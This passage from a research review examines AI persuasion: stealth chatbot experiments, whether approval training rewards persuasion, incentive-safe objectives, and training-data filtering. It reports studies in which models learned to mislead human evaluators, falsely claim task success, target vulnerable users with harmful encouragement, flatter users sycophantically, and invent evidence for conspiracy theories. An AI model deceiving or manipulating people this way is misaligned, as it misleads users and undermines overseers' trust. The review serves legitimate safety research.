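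The stealth chatbot was built to persuade, so its results give a rough upper limit on how much an ordinary assistant might persuade people on such a subject, not a measure of how much one does. If a chatbot that argues one side at every natural opening barely changes people's views, one that wasn't built to persuade should usually change them less.

The overt conversation moved participants by 21 points, close to the average of 20 that Chen and colleagues found in their survey experiment with chatbots arguing about college tuition. So the small stealth effect can't be due to unusually stubborn participants or an issue on which nobody changes their mind.

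The estimate of 0.034 standard deviations is imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size and Kalla made no statistical adjustments, the margin of error would be about ±0.09. Adjusting for people's earlier views would shrink that margin. Even at the top of the unadjusted range, about 0.12, the stealth effect would be only a third of the overt one.

Timing may explain some of the gap. The overt conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Fading at that rate would reduce the overt effect from 0.36 to between 0.13 and 0.15, still about four times the stealth effect.

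### Too few openings, or weaker arguments?

The average of 0.034 could have arisen in very different ways. The chatbot may have argued with everyone and moved hardly anybody. Or the policy may have come up with only one person in eleven, and the chatbot moved each of those people as far as an overt conversation would have (0.36 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.033). In the second case, stealth persuasion is powerful but opportunities for it are rare, and a chatbot would have much more influence on subjects that people bring up every day, such as health or money.

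Some evidence suggests that models persuade less when they hold back, even when they have a chance to persuade. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had chatbots steer shoppers towards sponsored products. Shoppers chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time when the researchers labelled those products and told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some of them, compared with 40.7% when the researchers instead instructed the model to conceal its persuasive intent. Some people would have chosen a sponsored product anyway, so concealment reduced the chatbot's effect by a larger proportion than these percentages suggest.

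People don't seem to be easier to persuade when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In the shopping experiment, the labels and the warning appeared to lower sales by 5.7 points, though that could be chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested persuasion on British policy issues and found that telling people about the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect.

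This may be because a model trying to be subtle argues less. The models in the British experiments also kept their goal secret, but they could argue for their position throughout the conversation. Kalla's stealth chatbot had to wait for an opening and make its case in passing, while the person was working on something else.

### Getting people to listen

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. These experiments estimate the effect on people who are already listening. The effect on a whole population is that estimate multiplied by the share of people who would listen.

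That share can be tiny. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of them replied, and between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that reply rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people and had an effect of 20 percentage points on everyone who replied would win over 340 people (100,000 × 0.017 × 0.20), or about one in 300 of those texted. This estimate is generous, since many people who reply won't stay for a full conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) also describes campaigns using the technology to hear from more voters and only sometimes to change their minds.

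In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

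Tadepalli goes further, arguing that AI persuasion hasn't appeared in the real world at all. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

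The election evidence is weak. Polls miss for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An AI-generated advertisement also can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. The influence operations are better evidence for the point about attention. They could produce as much text as they liked, but some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

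### When people ask for advice

People already go to chatbots for political advice, so chatbots may not need to draw them into political arguments. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on the eve of the midterms that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. A Pew Research Center survey that she cites found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, search for information with them.

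Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is already paying attention and has raised the subject themselves, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. Their conversation looks more like Kalla's overt condition than the stealth one. People also don't seem to find such conversations tedious, since participants in the British experiments typically continued well past the two required turns.

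This is a good reply to the argument about attention, but it doesn't make the survey figures good forecasts. In the surveys, the model argued for only one side because the researchers had told it to. Someone who asks an ordinary assistant about the minimum wage may get the case for both sides, and the effects could largely cancel out. The survey effects apply when a person seeks advice and the model also takes a side. The model might do so because a developer or app operator wants it to, or because it leans one way without anyone intending it. Poungpeth and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that models can influence people's beliefs without being told to persuade. But neither Kalla's experiment nor the instructed ones can show how large that influence is when people seek advice.

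A small average effect could also matter if one company's chatbot had that effect on all its users at once. Unlike a campaign, the developer of a popular assistant already has an audience. If Kalla's estimate of 1 percentage point is right, a developer that slanted a chatbot with 50 million users could shift half a million people on a single policy, enough to decide a close referendum. But the true effect could also be zero, and people who changed their minds would still hear the other side from everyone else.

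## Whether training on human approval is hidden persuasion training

A developer can reward persuasion without meaning to, because people sometimes approve of an answer that has persuaded them. If human-feedback training reinforces such answers often enough, the commercial models in these experiments were in effect trained to persuade.

### How approval can reward persuasion

Suppose an assistant gets half of a set of hard questions right. The people checking its answers approve 80% of the right ones and, because they are short of time, 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

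0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%

The developer hopes training will raise this figure by making more answers right. But the figure also rises if the wrong answers become more convincing. If people start approving 65% of the wrong ones, it becomes

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 72.5%

To reach 72.5% through accuracy alone, the assistant would have to answer 81% of the questions correctly. It may not be able to do that, but it can write a tidier argument for a wrong answer.

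A reward model trained on human approval also learns the raters' biases. If raters trust confident answers full of statistics, such answers score well whether or not they are correct, and training makes the language model produce them more often.

People also ask assistants for cover letters, sales emails and speeches. A rater comparing two cover letters will probably prefer the more persuasive one, so approval directly rewards persuasive writing, at least as far as the rater can judge it.

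On matters of opinion, though, training on approval may work against persuasion. The easiest way to please someone with strong views on immigration is to agree with them, which won't change their mind.

### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the first effect in two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

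Both models had about 7 billion parameters and had first learned to imitate example answers. The researchers then trained them with automatic rewards that stood in for human approval. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and another based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

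| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, and if we assume it didn't change at all, we can use the first two columns of figures to calculate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Each additional approval raises the approval rate, but it raises the error rate only if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is right. The extra approval of wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the changes in the two rates. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or essentially the whole rise in approval. For reading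 with general preferences, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points.

An evaluator who guessed at random in the reading task would have accepted half of the wrong answers. After the model's training, evaluators accepted 65% or 70% of them, so the model's arguments were steering evaluators towards the wrong choice.

Only some of this is persuasion. Some of the trained model's programs were harder to read and passed every test an evaluator wrote, which gets past a check without making an argument. In the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence, but it also simply wrote better, because it stopped defending one answer at the start and the other at the end.

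Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled people much less often. On the reading task, the model trained this way gave generally unconvincing explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

#### A rerun that found no effect

These results are now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that major bugs in the code may explain much of the effect. Chandna and colleagues argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three setups and found no evidence for the original claim. Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

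The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that training on a flawed reward can produce convincing mistakes. But it is no longer good evidence that ordinary human-feedback training does so, and we can infer little about commercial assistants from its percentages. One failed rerun doesn't rule out the effect, though, and Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

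### Training on users' thumbs-up

Carroll had also co-led an experiment in which rewarding a model for approval had much worse effects. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an assistant that already had safety training. They repeatedly had it talk to users, collected positive and negative ratings, and trained it to produce more of what the users liked. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

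| Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | Trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
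| Asking a political question | Agreement | Agree, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Two of the four situations involve persuasion as this reference uses the word. The model talked users out of a trip they wanted to take, and it made undecided users more likely to do something harmful. In the other two, it told people what they already wanted to hear. In the political situation, training on approval made the model agree with users rather than change their minds. This result is especially relevant because most of the persuasion experiments are about politics.

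Williams and colleagues then changed the personal-problem conversations so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and to encourage only them, while behaving properly with everyone else. This earned the most reward because the other 98% preferred sensible advice.

The safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, had little effect. When another model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from travelling instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change, so a developer relying on them could miss the problem.

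No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their setup for advice on harmful choices is unrealistic. The results show what a model can learn if some people give such feedback, but they don't measure how many people do. Paid raters also give a model less to exploit than users do, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater. It can learn weaknesses that raters share but can't tailor its answers to one person.

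#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A case with real users followed a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In its follow-up account on 2 May, it wrote that as well as flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

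OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from its automatic tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

This is good evidence that training on approval can push a widely used assistant in a direction its developer doesn't want. Here the push was mostly towards agreement, though urging someone to act on impulse is closer to persuasion. The episode doesn't explain why GPT-4o did so well in the British conversation experiments. The more persuasive version there dates from 27 March, about a month before the update, and OpenAI's account doesn't cover how well either version changed people's opinions.

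### The same base model with different post-training

If training on human approval were the main source of persuasive skill, an assistant trained that way should persuade much better than the same base model trained only by imitation. Two comparisons come close to testing this.

The first is the pilot for the 24-model study. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, which had extensive post-training including human feedback, was not significantly more persuasive than the versions Hackenburg and colleagues had tuned by imitation. They concluded that 10,000 examples were enough to match Meta's post-training on this task, but the pilot was too small to support such a strong conclusion, since it could not rule out an advantage of a few points for Meta's version.

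In the second comparison, between the two versions of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model in the British conversations, the results were 6.3 points with the researchers' general tuning and 8.7 with Alibaba's. The 2.4-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, but a gap that small could have gone undetected in the Llama pilot, so the two results don't conflict.

Alibaba's tuning might have worked better for reasons other than human approval, such as more or better examples. The researchers also used a light method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Apart from chance, the 2.4-point gap is therefore best read as the most that approval could have contributed in this pair. Even if approval produced the whole gap, the version tuned only by imitation had 72% of the chat version's effect. Allowing for chance, the gap could be anywhere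 from about 0.8 to 4 points, so approval produced at most a little under half of the effect.

Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o is less informative, because OpenAI hasn't published what changed in post-training and both versions were trained with human feedback. The newer version is more persuasive and less accurate, as one would expect if training had rewarded convincing mistakes, but a model that simply learned to offer more facts could show the same pattern.

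### Who wrote the tuning data

Both comparisons share a flaw. The researchers tuned their own versions by imitation, without any reward for approval, but those versions imitated answers written by other AI assistants.

| Dataset | Where the researchers used it | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Alpaca | Llama 2 pilot and all 22 open models in the single-message study | GPT-4 |
| OpenOrca | Llama 2 pilot | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
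| ShareGPT | Llama 2 pilot | ChatGPT, in conversations that users chose to share |
| UltraChat | The ten identically tuned models in the British conversations | ChatGPT, with a second copy playing the user |

OpenAI had trained all of these assistants on human feedback. The text they wrote included phrases such as "As an AI language model", which Hackenburg and colleagues filtered out before tuning. The "approval-free" version of Qwen may therefore have copied habits that the assistants learned from approval training, such as sounding confident or setting out reasons in a neat order. If so, comparing it with Alibaba's version understates the effect of approval training.

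The largest Llama might have learned to be persuasive by imitating UltraChat, which was written by models from the same family as GPT-3.5. In the British conversations, GPT-3.5 moved people by about 8.5 points and the Llama moved them by 8.7, though the similarity could be a coincidence.

The smaller models make that explanation less likely. All ten models imitated the same 100,000 conversations, yet their effects ranged from 1.2 to 8.7 points, so habits copied from ChatGPT can't explain the range on their own. Larger models may copy those habits more faithfully, which could explain part of the increase with size. But to argue well on a new subject, a model also needs the relevant facts and an understanding of the position it is defending. The 100,000 general conversations can't supply those for every issue the experiments covered, so most of that knowledge must come from pretraining.

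### Which evidence survives

GPT-3 is the clearest case. The version that wrote propaganda in the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues was trained only to predict text, which OpenAI had collected before ChatGPT existed. Neither training on human approval nor imitation of an assistant trained that way can explain why its articles persuaded people. But the articles mostly made obscure factual claims, so the result is narrower than the claim that language models become persuasive without being trained to persuade.

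The relation between model size and persuasion among the identically tuned models also still holds, with the reservation about faithful copying. How large their effects were is less certain evidence, because human approval may have contributed to the largest Llama's 8.7 points through ChatGPT's answers.

The challenge most weakens the results for commercial assistants, including the models that beat champion debaters. These results show that a company can produce a very persuasive model without aiming to, but not that the model would have been as persuasive without ever being rewarded for pleasing people.

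To measure how much training on human approval adds to persuasiveness, researchers could tune a base model on answers written only by people, train a copy of that tuned model on human approval, and test how well each version persuades volunteers. If the approval-trained copy did much better, it would be wrong to call the persuasive skill of today's assistants untrained. If the two were close, developers could not expect to remove much of that skill by dropping approval training.

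## What follows for an objective that never rewards persuasion

Dropping approval training would remove one accidental reward for persuasion. A developer could go further and make sure that changing someone's mind never raises a model's reward at all. The case for expecting a persuasive model anyway has three premises:

1. Persuading people in text depends mostly on general abilities, such as writing clearly, following instructions, recalling relevant facts and responding to what someone has said.
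2. Any objective that produces a useful assistant rewards those abilities.
3. A model with those abilities can use them to persuade when a prompt or a goal calls for it.

If all three are true, a model can become persuasive even though nobody ever rewarded it for persuading.

The best evidence for premise 1 is that GPT-4 lost about two-thirds of its persuasive effect when researchers barred it from using facts and reasoning against conspiracy theories. The 24-model study also supports the premise, but its evidence is only correlational: the larger models' advantage went along with being able to write a readable message for the right side. Other results narrow the premise, because they suggest that fluency and a ready supply of facts matter more than skill at hard problems. OpenAI's o1 reasons much better than GPT-4o but did no better on the Reddit test, and exam scores didn't predict which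 commercial chatbot would persuade best.

Premise 2 hardly needs an experiment, because a model can't predict encyclopaedia articles well without absorbing facts, and an assistant that wrote badly or ignored instructions would be useless. Nearly every experiment that gave a general-purpose model only a prompt supports premise 3. The main exception is the small trial in which GPT-4 did no better than neutral sentences.

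Two results support the conclusion directly, and would do so even if premise 1 listed the wrong abilities. GPT-3 wrote convincing propaganda after pretraining alone. Persuasiveness also increased with scale across the ten identically tuned models, although their tuning rewarded only imitation.

The conclusion is only that a model can become persuasive under an objective that never rewards persuasion. It doesn't imply that every gain in capability makes a model more persuasive, or that a persuasive model will try to persuade anyone.

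### When a system gains from influencing people

Several researchers have worked out how to design an objective so that a system gains nothing by influencing people. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw the system as a graph, with one node for its decision, one or more for its reward and others for the rest of the situation, and arrows from causes to effects. In their example, an algorithm recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions.

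To test whether the algorithm gains from changing opinions, they compare two quantities:

E[U] and E[U with X as it would be under decision d]

Here U is the total reward, X is the user's opinion and d is some other choice of posts. In the second quantity, the opinion is what d would have produced, but the posts stay the same. If the two quantities differ for every optimal policy, the algorithm has what they call an instrumental control incentive over the opinion.

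They prove that such an incentive is possible only if arrows lead from the decision to the opinion and from the opinion to the reward. A designer can therefore rule it out by cutting that path. In the example, the designer could reward the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that making the user angrier or more extreme would not increase the reward.

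Using a prediction about the user as the objective avoids rewarding persuasion only if the prediction is about the user before any posts have influenced them. If it includes the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, the objective can still reward persuasion. Reward models trained on human ratings can fail to meet this condition, because raters may score an answer after it has persuaded them.

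The proof also doesn't rule out side effects. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy might shift a person's opinion in the same direction even though the shift earns no reward. Their method doesn't compare the strength of incentives, and it requires the designer to know what causes what.

### Rewarding everything except the influence

Some objectives need to reward a system for part of its effect on the world but not for its effect on people's beliefs. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They propose calculating the reward as if the system's chosen action had not affected the delicate thing.

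One example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points, but a person is standing on it. The long path is worth 1 point. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. With the path-specific objective, the agent scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

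The objective removes the agent's reason to push the person, but the agent can still do so. In a variant where it acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes the short path.

Removing a system's reason to influence people isn't always enough to prevent harm. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Their objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. The method is safe only if what it is meant to protect is also "stable", meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm.

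They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically while facing influences from many directions. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, a stealth chatbot barely changed people's views, which is consistent with this.

### Whose preferences should count

"Never reward persuasion" is also harder to specify than it sounds, because people's preferences change while they use a system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a user called Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. At first, Bob would rate this at −100. Once he believes in conspiracies, he rates each further dose at +100. If the reward is Bob's rating at each moment, three doses earn

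−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

which is more than the system earns by leaving him alone, if that is worth zero.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under that standard would be to keep him one and steer him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious flaw in each. Some reward influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that the system often can't do anything. The researchers don't want to rule out all influence, since a tutor or therapy chatbot is supposed to change how people think.

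They also identify one way an objective can restrict what a system learns. If a form of influence takes at least ten steps, a system that trains only on shorter interactions can't carry it out during training. Short training conversations could therefore prevent a model from discovering slow forms of manipulation through reinforcement learning. But they wouldn't remove what the model had already learned from pretraining text, or rule out influence that works in a single step, as clickbait does.

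Apart from that restriction, these proposals offer guarantees about the best policy for a given objective. They don't measure what a trained model can do under a different objective. A trained model also may not follow the best policy. For example, it may keep persuasive behavior from pretraining even when the objective doesn't reward it.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant writes software and a reviewer decides whether to accept it. The assistant can put its effort into the work, which passes with probability 0.6, or into persuading the reviewer, which succeeds with probability 0.7. It earns 1 point for passing and nothing otherwise. The developer can base the reward on the reviewer's verdict or on a fixed test that the assistant can't influence.

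| What earns the point | Expected reward for doing the work | Expected reward for talking the reviewer round | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's verdict | 0.6 | 0.7 | Talk the reviewer round |
| A fixed test of the software | 0.6 | 0 | Do the work |

With the fixed test, the reviewer's opinion no longer affects the reward, so the assistant has no incentive to persuade. But it can still succeed 70% of the time if a user later asks it to convince the same reviewer to approve a budget, or if someone gives it a goal that depends on the reviewer's signature without mentioning persuasion.

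Training on the fixed test could even improve the assistant's ability to persuade, although the objective never rewards persuasion. For example, if the assistant learns more about software and its pass rate rises from 0.6 to 0.8, it can also answer the reviewer's technical objections better. Its success rate at persuasion might then rise from 0.7 to 0.75.

The fixed test would still have prevented some learning. If the assistant could persuade the reviewer 65% of the time after pretraining, and practice on the reviewer raised this to 70%, using the test from the start would have prevented the five-point increase.

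A fixed test is also easier to find for software than for most other work. No program can check whether a policy briefing is balanced or a letter of condolence is kind, so a developer usually has to rely on someone's judgment, which the assistant may be able to influence.

### What leaving out the reward still achieves

Leaving out targeted training makes a model less persuasive, so a developer who wants a less persuasive assistant has good reason to leave it out. This is consistent with the argument from general competence, because most of the effect measured in the British experiments was present before the targeted training.

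The benefit is easy to lose if the developer publishes the model's parameters, since other people can then train it to persuade. The more lasting benefit may be that the model would be less likely to try to persuade people in ordinary use.

Persuasiveness might also level off as models improve, as Hackenburg and colleagues' forecast for single messages suggests. That would limit how much worse the problem could get, but a model near their estimated ceiling would still be very persuasive by the standards of these experiments.

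If the ceiling on persuasion comes from people's resistance to any argument, there is also less reason to leave out persuasion training, because general-purpose models would eventually get close to the ceiling without it and the training would add little. If the training can raise the ceiling, leaving it out would still be worthwhile.

### Informing people and misleading them

A more optimistic response is that the experiments mostly measure how well models inform people. Models told to use facts were the most persuasive in the British experiments, and giving someone relevant facts usually helps them.

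The same ability also works for false conclusions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory, with permission to lie. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false.

| Version of GPT-4o | People | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
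|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |

Effects are in points out of 100. Neither version was significantly more persuasive in one direction than in the other. The experiment had no control group, but earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

The model could persuade people without constantly making false claims. When the standard version argued for a theory, the fact-checker rated about 23% of its main claims as clearly false. Belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims. A model can mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

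On average, arguing for a false theory worked about as well as arguing against it, though the truth had some advantages. With the first version, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Correcting the false claims immediately afterwards brought belief below its starting point.

A developer wouldn't want to remove a model's ability to persuade entirely, because an assistant that could never change anyone's beliefs couldn't talk a patient out of a dangerous medical myth.

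### Filtering the skill out of the training data

If changing the reward leaves the skill in place, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. Researchers have had some success with this approach for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

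The filtered models did about as well as other models on unrelated tests but scored at chance on one test of hazardous biology. Fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text didn't fully restore the knowledge, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Other groups have tried variations on this method. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's training data. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed medical words and phrases rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to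 predict such text badly.

| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% |
| Rathi and Radford | The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Relearning medicine took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone |

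The drop in the first row is a third of the model's advantage over guessing. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging for developers of large models. But the largest model they trained had only 1.8 billion parameters.

#### Why persuasion is harder to separate

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. Their explanation is speculative, but if it is right, persuasion would probably be difficult to filter out.

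Persuasion draws on precise facts, but these cover every subject people disagree about. A model arguing about housing needs to know about rents and planning rules, and one arguing about vaccines needs to know about medicine. Models learn most of this from news, reference works and textbooks, and would be poor assistants without it. Removing only openly persuasive writing from the training data would leave these facts in place.

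Even that narrower filter would be hard to build, because persuasive passages also turn up in novels, court reports and news stories that quote politicians. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, picked up some French from short phrases scattered through English documents. A model might pick up persuasion from scattered passages in the same way. Filtering individual passages could help only if a classifier could tell persuasion from explanation.

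A filtered model could also get its arguments from outside its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with a search engine could likewise look up the facts it needed to persuade someone.

Retraining would probably be easier too. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to restoring hazardous knowledge may be finding good training text, and they note that one set of biosecurity and similar materials cost over $200,000 to produce. Persuasive writing is free and plentiful, and Anthropic's 2024 arguments come with persuasiveness ratings.

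Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a more flexible method. With Anthropic's support, researchers at AE Studio gave a model separate modules for subjects such as virology. Only the virology module could learn from virology text, so deleting that module removed most of the model's virology knowledge and left the rest of the model working normally. But Anthropic warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Persuasion is probably one of them, since much of it consists of general knowledge and clear writing.

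Filtering training data might work better against specific tactics. Chen and colleagues suggest removing documents that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage, which might make a model both less capable of such behaviour and less likely to attempt it. Removing manuals on emotional manipulation might have a similar effect. It might not make a model much less persuasive, however, because Gemini's use of manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how many people it persuaded.

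None of these filtering experiments measured persuasion. A direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same data, but with editorials, sermons, speeches and advertisements removed for one of them. After identical post-training, researchers could compare how far each model moved volunteers' opinions.

### Limiting what a persuasive model does

Developers can also limit how a model uses its persuasive skill without removing it. In another experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. When it argued against them, it was about as persuasive as without that instruction.

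The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't do so and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the others:

0.852 × 7.8 + 0.148 × (−14.4) ≈ 4.5

So weaker arguments account for about four points of the drop in persuasiveness, and refusals for about three. A rise of 7.8 points remained despite the accuracy rule, since GPT-4o could still mislead people with true statements.

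Some models stay within a similar limit without being instructed to. In a fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, the researchers tested four newer models and allowed every model to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the models to promote a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
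| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and people believed them less afterwards, so it could clearly still persuade.

How often a model tries to persuade can also change from one release to the next. FAR.AI has tracked this with the persuasion benchmark introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). After FAR.AI showed its results to developers, newer versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT and Claude made far fewer attempts to persuade people on harmful topics, according to FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

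The improvement didn't last at Google. In the February 2026 retest by Kowal and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro complied almost every time on plainly harmful topics, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its compliance also varied without any retraining, from about 90% when it was set to reason briefly before answering to 25% when it was set to reason for longer.

Refusals can also be narrow. In the same retest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused nearly all the plainly harmful requests but only 15% to 20% of requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control of AI. Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, since it readily promoted conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiment.

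Removing such limits is also easier than restoring missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford point out that refusal training leaves the ability in the underlying model, where someone can bring it out with a cleverly worded prompt or further fine-tuning.
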